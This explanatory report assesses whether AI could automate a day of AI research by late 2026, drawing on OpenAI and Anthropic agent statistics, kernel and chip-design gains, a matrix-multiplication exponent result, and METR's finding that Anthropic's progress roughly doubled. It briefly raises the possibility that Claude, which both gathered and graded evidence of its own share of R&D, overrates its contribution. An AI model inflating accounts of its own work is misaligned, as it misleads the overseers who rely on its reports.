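Because success rates vary this much between kinds of task, a change in what researchers assign to agents could raise the overall rate without any improvement in the models. For example, suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of their assignments to two-fifths, and serving makes up the rest, their overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents.

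The September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so it is not obvious that they shifted towards easier work. If they also gave agents harder tasks within each length group, the published figures understate how much the models improved. Researchers may also have learned to write better instructions. Separating these effects would require giving old and new models the same sample of tasks, which is roughly what a benchmark does.

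How high the success rate is matters more to the forecast than why it rose. If researchers learn which day-long tasks agents can do and delegate those, the agents are still doing a day's research work. But a success rate that rises this way is weak evidence of how well agents would do the tasks that researchers kept for themselves.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

In its September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". A few days is several times longer than the day in Dalrymple's forecast, and OpenAI made the announcement almost four months before his deadline.

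It is hard at first to see how this fits with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours. Extending the October curve to 24 human hours, or three working days, gives an unaided success rate of about 17%. (The Rundown AI and EconoTimes report no measured rate for tasks longer than eight hours.)

Both can still be true, because the definition of the intern does not include a success rate. A system that completes one in six three-day tasks "can carry out" such tasks in some sense, but an employer would not consider an intern with that record reliable.

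The definition also covers only well-defined tasks, while the success rates cover whatever researchers delegated, including jobs with vague goals. Agents can do much better on well-defined tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude is given a program that trains a small model and has to make the program run as fast as possible. The goal and the correctness checks never change. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was achieving about a 52-fold speedup. On a task like this, agents had by then gone well beyond a day of human work.

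"Under human direction" probably makes the biggest difference. OpenAI said that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% success rate without help would account for less than half of all successes, and the total rate with help would be above 70%. This calculation is rough because the two reports used different methods and agents may have needed less help by the autumn. It shows how the same agents could look like useful interns to a researcher who checks on them and still fail most day-long tasks when left alone.

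Earlier descriptions of the goal suggested more independence. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" research intern, a word that OpenAI's September definition does not use. OpenAI's own record of interventions makes it doubtful that the company has met the stricter description.

The interventions applied to tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) mistakenly reported that agents took that long, but an agent might have finished in minutes.

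The September announcement is good evidence that agents could do more than a day of well-defined research with some supervision. It does not show that they could finish the work without anyone stepping in, which the delegated-work reading of Dalrymple's forecast requires. If "automate" allows for a few corrections along the way, one could reasonably say that the forecast came true at OpenAI by September.

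### Anthropic's measure of work led by Claude

Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as a way for the public to track how far AI is building its own successors.

"Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The term comes from an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and leading, to work AI does with no human involvement. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work, but it did none of the work without human involvement.

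The Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 kinds of task in its most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of AI contribution. The index weights tasks by the human working time they involve.

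The obvious weakness is that Claude both gathered and graded the evidence. A model that overrates its own contribution could do so at both stages, and using a separate copy does not help much if the copies share that bias. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor numbers like this one, which would be a real check on the bias.

Claude may also have improved less suddenly than the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. If Claude does slightly less than half of a common task in February and slightly more than half in August, all the working time spent on that task could move from "collaborates" to "leads". Many such modest improvements could make the index rise steeply.

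The 26% is a share of all AI R&D work, including work that staff never delegate, whereas OpenAI's 35% is a success rate on delegated work, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI's agents do more. Claude could have succeeded at nearly everything it led and still have led only 26% of the work. In an eight-hour day with an average mixture of tasks, 26% is about two hours, and a person would still supervise that work.

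Anthropic has published one figure that fits the delegated-work reading of the forecast more closely. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks in Anthropic's records reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The 76% rate is much higher than any OpenAI reported for long tasks five months earlier.

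But open-ended tasks can be short. Anthropic defines them as problems without a clear specification, and such a problem could take a person 20 minutes. The example it gives is long enough. An upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the single debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. If most of the open-ended tasks were like this one, agents at Anthropic met the delegated-work reading in the spring. However, Anthropic chose the example and has not published success rates by human working time, so there is no way to tell.

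### Agents' total output

If the forecast refers to the total volume of work, no single task has to last a day. Before June, OpenAI's research organisation ran less than one eight-hour agent workday for every day of human labour. By mid-August it ran 3.1. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day.

These numbers measure how long agents ran, so 5.7 workdays, or about 46 hours, does not mean that agents did the work of 5.7 people. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the August figure adds up the running time of many agents working at once, including "subagents" that other agents started. The total includes time an agent spends pursuing a bad idea, repeating another agent's search or doing work that nobody will use. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast without changing anything else, the figure would fall even though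 the results would be the same.

Anthropic's experiment with automated safety research shows how far running time can be from human time. Agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and proposed and tested their own hypotheses. They closed 97% of the performance gap that Anthropic was measuring, over 800 cumulative hours. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. Eight hundred hours is 100 agent workdays, but it makes little sense to call the result 100 days of research, since two people working for 50 days might have done better or worse. (The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the way of scoring it.)

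Still, agents don't need to be very efficient to pass. With 5.7 workdays of running time, they would match one researcher's daily output if each hour replaced just over ten minutes of human work, after subtracting the time people spent on instructions and checking. That seems easily achievable, since agents often work much faster than people when things go well, as in Anthropic's example of the crashing training jobs.

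In an OpenAI survey of 101 of its researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. For a team of ten, this makes the agents worth about four people, which is more than one researcher's daily output. It is slightly less than one extra researcher for every existing one, because a team whose agents added that much should be willing to give up half its people. The question was hypothetical, and losing colleagues would also leave more computing power for those who stayed, so respondents may have valued the agents at somewhat less than four people.

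Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate in March, when the median answer among 130 research employees was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was sceptical of such claims, and said that better measurements would be hard but feasible. METR's trial gives good reason for caution, because its programmers thought AI had helped them when it had slowed them down. But even if the true figure were two, each researcher's agents would be adding as much output as one researcher produces without AI.

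Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors in Anthropic's systems, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. At 250 working days a year, that is 1,000 days of work, or about a day and a quarter per fix. Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to this for four years, so the fixes were surely worth less to the company than four years of salary. They are still real work, and far more of it than the volume reading requires.

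Other measures of activity give conflicting evidence about how much research this produced. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a reader's analysis on LessWrong, noted that OpenAI's November report showed steep growth in agent use and in lines of code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of computing power may explain this, or researchers may be running better-chosen or larger experiments. But if agents had multiplied researchers' whole output, one would expect more experiments, so the levelling off suggests that much of the new code did not lead to an experiment.

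The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the list prices OpenAI charges outside developers. That was up 62% from September, though OpenAI noted that a switch to more expensive models could explain part of the increase. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost as much as a well-paid employee, but OpenAI presumably pays less.

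### Choosing the work and judging the results

Company records give little support to the whole-day reading. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", a common term for low-quality material that AI produces in bulk. Slop is a particular problem for someone who has to judge results. If an agent produces ten plausible analyses and three are wrong, the researcher must read all ten carefully, which may take longer than doing the important ones herself.

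The September report used a scheme from Epoch AI to divide agents' output among six phases of AI R&D, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. Planning's share of output would understate its importance, since choosing an experiment takes far fewer words than writing the code for it. OpenAI said more directly that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

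There are some signs that agents are starting to contribute ideas. Interviewees credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. Helping to generate an insight is much less than completing a day of research alone, but ideas are the part of that day to which agents had contributed least.

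Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a direction that turned out badly. It showed models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion as better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

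The improvement is interesting, but the absolute numbers are not as good as they look, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. A model no better than the researcher overall could still win most of these comparisons. In over a third of cases, Mythos Preview failed to beat a choice already known to be a detour. Anthropic says the comparison was not like-for-like and that large gaps remain between Claude and people in choosing goals.

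METR reached a similar conclusion in its outside study of Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". No company has reported a trial on randomly chosen days like the one described earlier. Until one does, the forecast cannot be confirmed under the whole-day reading, and what companies have reported suggests that agents would fail such a trial.

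### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

OpenAI's figures for October imply a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours on delegated research. METR's tests imply about 59 hours for the best model in the middle of that month, if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months after Opus 4.6, the rate that Kinniment and colleagues estimated. The OpenAI horizon is some 27 times shorter, whereas Greenblatt had guessed at a gap of only two or three times for typical company work.

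In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used this gap as his central argument against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the same models' time horizons were 33 times longer on benchmarks than in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than in Google's. By the same standard, the horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of very rapid progress, were more than 110 times too long. He also argued that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

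Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the technical summary it published with the model. Naam estimated that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours according to benchmarks, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by the October success rates, which is reassuring given how rough that estimate is.

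Google's similar result makes it less likely that OpenAI's low success rates came from a quirk of its classifier or its staff's habits. At nine minutes, agents at Google were even further than those at OpenAI from dependable day-long research.

Naam attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are selected. A program must be able to score them, which favours clear-cut problems over the messier ones in real work. METR's results on messier tasks support him. METR also times people who are new to a project, and on METR's own software they took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, this difference alone could explain much of the gap, even if nobody has overstated what the models can do.

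Naam lists three objections from critics in an addendum. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) may not be the right basis for the comparison. METR had not measured recent models reliably above 16 hours, so Naam converted their ECI scores into time horizons using the past relationship between the two. The ECI had been rising by about 15.5 points a year while time horizons doubled about three times a year, so an error of only five ECI points would double or halve the converted horizon.

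The 26.7-hour figure does look too high. Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of 70 minutes in February, and doubling that every 3.6 months gives about 4.4 hours by 1 September. Starting from the most favourable alternative curve gives 8.7 hours. Using these figures instead of the ECI would reduce the gap with OpenAI from 133 times to between 22 and 44 times. So the objection is right that Naam's largest ratios are too high, but a large gap remains without the ECI.

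Another objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that does not exist, or to improve a result that nobody can improve. METR makes sure that its tasks can be solved, at least in principle, but a company's records include every impossible request. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent would not reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

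If 30% of the tasks in both of OpenAI's groups were impossible, agents in October would have finished 66% of the possible tasks that take two to four hours and 50% of those that take four to eight. The estimated 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 hours to 5.7, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 77. Naam's ratio of 33 for the same models would fall to about seven, which is within the range METR found between contractors and its own staff.

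Nobody has published the true share of impossible tasks, and 30% may be too high. There is also no human comparison. METR's contractors failed in almost half of their attempts at tasks that METR believed possible, so a person given OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour assignments, with no chance to ask questions, would surely fail some of them. If people finished 70%, the agents' 35% would be half the human rate. On the delegated-work reading, agents would then be closer to meeting the forecast than the raw figure suggests, but would still fall short at eight hours.

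The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Its 76% success rate on open-ended tasks and its claim that Claude leads a quarter of its R&D are evidence for this. Grendel1209 doubted it because OpenAI's latest models were not far behind Anthropic's, and expected similar effects on research at both companies unless they were pursuing very different strategies. Epoch's index supports this doubt, since Anthropic and OpenAI held its top two places in November.

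Still, two companies could get quite different results from similar models. Anthropic's staff may delegate better, or its models may be better at the long, loosely defined tasks that benchmarks miss. Most of the evidence that could settle this is secret. Naam complained that Anthropic had not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Dalrymple's forecast is correct if even one company succeeded. If any company's agents were finishing at least half of their day-long research tasks unaided by the end of 2026, that company was most likely Anthropic, but it has not published the success rates by task length that would show this.

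## Mathematics and computer science in AI development

Dalrymple expected AI to speed up its own development by improving itself in mathematics and computer science, according to Storyboard18's account of the Guardian interview. By late 2026 AI had sped up some of the code and circuits behind AI models, mostly with engineers directing the work. It had also proved exactly how the amount of computation needed to multiply matrices grows with their size, but this result will probably do little to speed up training.

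### Where mathematics enters the making of a model

A language model consists mainly of matrices, which are grids of numbers. During training, a computer multiplies them by other matrices that represent pieces of text, so many times that slightly reducing the computation in each multiplication saves a lot in total.

Developers can train and run models more efficiently by writing better kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Clark notes that kernels determine how much of a developer's computing power does useful work, both in training and in running a model. Training algorithms that need fewer steps, numerical methods that work with less precise numbers, and better chip designs can also improve efficiency.

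Savings like these matter more to Dalrymple's argument than faster programming in general, because they ease the shortage of computing power. If an agent makes a researcher's kernels run twice as fast, she can run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

Kernels also suit AI because agents can check them in seconds. An agent can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, confirm that the outputs match and time both. It can repeat this thousands of times without human help. Engineers can likewise simulate a circuit before manufacturing it, and a proof checker can confirm a theorem. A new training algorithm is harder to check, since a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

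### Faster training code

The average speed-up on Anthropic's training-code test was 16.5 times with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 30 times with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Clark. It rose to 52 times with Mythos Preview in April, and Data Science Dojo reported almost 70 times with the later Claude Mythos 5.

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up, so Opus 4.5 had beaten a day's human work on this test more than a month before Dalrymple's interview. This is a single task, so it adds only a little to the case on the benchmark reading. Dividing Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up by four doesn't give the number of days a person would need, because each further speed-up is usually harder to find. A person might need weeks to reach 52-fold, or might never reach it.

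The 52-fold speedup is weak evidence about real training runs. The program runs on an ordinary processor, while companies train their models on thousands of specialised chips that have to exchange data constantly. The starting code also left a lot of room for improvement, whereas specialists have been optimising the companies' code for years. Making a real training run 52 times faster would cut its computing cost by 98%, a saving that would be easy to notice.

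Gains in working systems are much smaller. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent built on Gemini, sped up by 23% an important kernel used to train Gemini, according to Metavert's *Matrix Multiplication*. If that kernel took up, say, 5% of the training time, the whole run would be about 1% shorter. A 1% saving on a very expensive training run is worth a lot of money, but a company would need dozens of such savings to change the pace of progress noticeably.

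AlphaEvolve's kernel also shows that AI was improving AI training before the forecast, which fits Dalrymple's view that the feedback loop had already begun.

Other companies have also started to use AI for kernels. Clark describes work at Meta on generating them automatically for the company's own infrastructure, and a research project on kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. In July 2026, StorageNewsletter (2026) reported that OpenAI and AMD were using Codex and other agentic tools, among other means, to improve the software for AMD's graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI training. AMD's own account of the joint work called this part "AI-assisted GPU programming", which suggests that people were still closely involved. Neither account gives the share of the code that AI wrote or how much faster the code ran.

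AI may help most with code for less common chips. Few programmers know these chips well, so their existing kernels are likely to be further from optimal. If agents could quickly write good kernels for any chip, AI developers would also have more suppliers to choose from, which might ease the shortage of computing power by more than a few per cent.

### Chip design

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes how its models improved the arithmetic circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip. The models also improved several processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor follows. OpenAI also tested chip design from start to finish by having a model design a RISC-V core from a specification.

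OpenAI also worked on an unreleased AMD GPU. Ferreira (2026) reported in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* that the companies had allegedly fitted a year's worth of chip development into under five months. PPA stands for power, performance and area, which chip designers trade off against each other. A chip with better PPA might run faster, use less electricity or take up less silicon, and the 14% figure doesn't show how the improvement divides between them.

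If a 14% gain from a few months of design work went entirely into speed, 100 of the improved GPUs would do the work of 114 built to the original design. OpenAI and AMD have agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and the same gain across all of them would be like adding another 0.8 gigawatts.

The claim that a year's development took under five months is in some ways more interesting than the 14%. It implies working at least 2.4 times as fast, a large gain in a field that already has experienced engineers and good tools. But the comparison relies on the companies' estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken, and such estimates are easy to get wrong, as METR's trial with programmers showed.

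None of this could have done much for AI progress in 2026. A manufacturer has to make the AMD chip and data centres have to install it before anyone can train a model on it. Jalapeño is further along, but OpenAI designed it for inference (running finished models). It could still help research indirectly, since agents and reinforcement learning use a lot of inference.

### A better exponent for matrix multiplication

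The standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix reduces the total to about n^2.81. Mathematicians call the lowest achievable power the exponent of matrix multiplication. By 2024 they had shown that it was at most about 2.371, and many expected it to be 2.

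OpenAI's models proved in autumn 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026) describes the two halves of the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. On 2 October, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is no higher than 9/4, and several outside mathematicians then proved this in their own ways. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is no lower.

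The November proof works by contradiction. It assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and uses that algorithm to repeatedly compress a network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than another theorem allows, so no such algorithm can exist.

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, which is a realistic size for a language model, the standard method takes 10¹² multiplications, while n^2.25 is only 10⁹. This looks like a thousandfold saving. But an exponent describes how the cost grows with n and leaves out the constant factor in front. If the new method takes c × n^2.25 multiplications, the saving depends on c:

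| Constant factor c | Multiplications at n = 10,000, compared with the standard method | Size at which the two methods tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 times fewer | n ≈ 22 |
| 1,000 | The same | n = 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 times more | n = 100 million |

These constants are invented, but large ones are normal for algorithms of this kind. The methods behind the earlier record of 2.371 are useless in practice because their constants are so large. With a constant of a million, the new method would break even only on matrices that take up about 20 million gigabytes each, at two bytes per number.

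*Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an explicit algorithm in late October, a step towards practical use because programmers can count its operations and try to reduce them. Even a small constant factor would not make the algorithm practical on its own, though, since chips also spend time moving numbers in and out of memory.

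Strassen's much simpler method shows how much this can matter. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations and moves three trillion bytes a second, roughly like a leading GPU from 2023. Multiplying two matrices of size 10,000 in the standard way takes about two trillion operations (counting additions), or 2 milliseconds. One round of Strassen's method removes an eighth of that work, which saves 0.25 milliseconds, but it also requires 18 extra additions of half-size matrices. If the chip reads two blocks from memory and writes one back for each addition, it moves 2.7 billion bytes, which takes 0.9 milliseconds. Strassen's method is then about a third slower than the standard one.

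Programmers can avoid some of this traffic by combining the additions with other steps, and in this example Strassen's method is faster for matrices with more than about 36,000 rows. Fast methods also tend to magnify rounding errors, which matters because developers already train models with low-precision numbers to save time. Maier concludes that the new exponent would not change practical computing. The AI-written kernels in use are a different kind of achievement, since engineers judge them by how much time they save on a real chip.

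The November half of the result limits future progress because it rules out any algorithm with a lower exponent, however capable the AI that looks for one. The limit is loose at the sizes that matter for training. At n = 10,000, it requires at least half a billion multiplications, while the standard method uses 2,000 times as many.

### What the theorem shows about ability

If mathematics counts as research and development, AI did far more than a day of it in autumn 2026, including work on the matrix multiplication exponent, which people had studied for more than fifty years. In an earlier project that Clark describes, mathematicians directed a Gemini model at around 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, only one of which they considered interesting. The autumn results show that the best models had become much stronger since then, but not how often they fail.

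Automatic checking also mattered here. OpenAI used the proof checker Lean to confirm that the exponent is 9/4, but it also released many results that no computer had checked. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised 14 others the same day. AI R&D has no equivalent of Lean for deciding whether a new idea will improve a large model.

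### Ideas that are expensive to check

Agents do less well when each check requires training a model. Clark cites PostTrainBench, in which an agent has to fine-tune a small language model to score as highly as possible on a particular benchmark. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, while the versions the models' own developers fine-tuned scored 51%. The agents had the advantage of tuning for one benchmark at a time, though the developers probably had much more time and computing power. By contrast, on CORE-Bench, where an agent only has to rerun a published paper's code and answer questions about the results, scores rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

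The best evidence that AI has contributed ideas is the account by OpenAI's researchers that Codex helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. A good insight about pretraining could matter far more than a faster kernel, because it might improve every later model for the same amount of computing power. However, the account doesn't describe the insights or measure their effect, and "helped generate" could mean anything from proposing the central idea to running the experiment that suggested it. It is still some evidence that AI was starting to speed up its own development.

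Anthropic's staff saw a large gap between test results and research ability in the spring. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of that model's system card, lists a 399-fold speed-up in a kernel test and says the model had saturated all of Anthropic's task-based tests of automated R&D. Yet only one of 18 people in an internal survey thought it could replace an entry-level employee. Anthropic judged that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model, according to a passage of the card quoted in a forum thread by andsoitis.

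Clark and Anthropic both argue that AI could speed up its own development without much creativity. They think most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. One Anthropic employee said that people come up with the ideas, and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

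This argument is plausible for the engineering, but scaling up is the part of AI R&D that uses the most computing power. Agents can fix a broken training run in minutes but still have to wait weeks to find out whether the finished model is better. Faster kernels and chips shorten that wait, but the gains reported in working systems so far are far less than tenfold.

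## Whether AI progress sped up

AI probably improved faster in 2026 than in earlier years, at least on tasks with clear answers. The strongest evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was helping to improve them. But the speed-up began in late 2025, when, by most readings of Dalrymple's forecast, AI could not yet do a day's research. Anthropic has also kept secret most of the evidence about what caused it.

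### What METR saw at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic.

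The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that for these models, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees gained access. That is when a model can start helping to build its successor. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing this material could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. Without it, though, outsiders can't check METR's central conclusion.

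Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. It had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

### Measuring the pace

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). In its basic form, the index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty:

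expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−k(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- k is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

Fitting all the scores together makes it possible to compare models that were given different tests. But a point on the index has no natural meaning, so "twice as fast" only means twice as many points a year.

METR compared the AECI trend from March 2024 to October 2025 with the trend since then. In his *Shortform* thread on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) puts the new slope at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. On this measure, Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled.

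| METR's estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the shape of the curve. Much of the wider range comes from different assumptions about how difficult the tasks in a benchmark are. The harder a benchmark's last few tasks are compared with the rest, the more a model has to improve to go from 80% to 90%. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the 1.9 figure is much less certain than its interval suggests.

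METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Epoch AI's own index gives a result close to 1.4. The best score was 154 in January, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is about 23 points a year, or 1.5 times the earlier pace of 15.5. This is only a rough check, because it uses just two scores and Epoch AI revised its method during the year (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

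METR's time horizons show a smaller change, doubling only 1.2 times as fast in its November estimate as in its January one. But a trend line fitted to older and newer models together would show only part of a recent acceleration.

 The data support a faster pace much better than they support any particular multiple.

### Why METR credits AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR called the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

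The most obvious rival explanation for the acceleration is more computing power. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Anthropic's training runs kept growing, but growth at the usual rate does not explain faster progress.

Hiring is harder to dismiss as a cause. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one of them thought it was probably the biggest factor. But as with computing power, hiring could explain an acceleration only if Anthropic hired faster or better than before. Another researcher favoured a different non-AI cause, which Anthropic redacted.

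The interviews do suggest that AI could have helped by letting researchers test more ideas. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. The researcher in the invented working day could test her suspicion about duplicates and several others. She would gain less if the extra ideas were worse or if testing them had to wait for chips.

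METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI became the main factor later. The evidence for that change is mostly redacted, so the 80% figure is best treated as an informed guess by people who saw more of the evidence than the public can.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, includes a test for this kind of speed-up. The test requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D, and that the increase be plausibly due to AI automating that work.

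Anthropic's public statements moved closer to the threshold during 2026. In April it described the acceleration from AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic said its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident of this because its tests were becoming too easy for the models. The private version of the August report gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

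METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The case is close, because an overall pace of exactly twice the old one would satisfy the first condition only if METR's baseline was also Anthropic's fastest earlier rate, and METR warned that the baseline might have been unusually slow. But AI was already helping somewhat during 2025, so a baseline without any AI might have been even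 slower.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their work is only part of what makes models better. Cotra worked out how much more in three steps.

She starts from the idea that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed:

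S = (A − c)/(1 − c)

- S is how many times faster algorithms must improve.
- A is the overall acceleration.
- c is the share of earlier progress that came from growth in training compute.

For a doubling (A = 2), S is 2.5 if computing power accounted for a third of earlier progress and 3 if it accounted for half. This matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. She widened that range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

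Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra used a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs. If experiments get no more computing power than the old trend would have given them, the labour uplift has to be:

L = S^(1/a)

Here a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. Cotra gave labour and computing power equal weight (a = 0.5), so L is the square of S, or 4 to 9. The answer depends heavily on that choice:

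| Weight on labour | Uplift if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | Uplift if they improve 3 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
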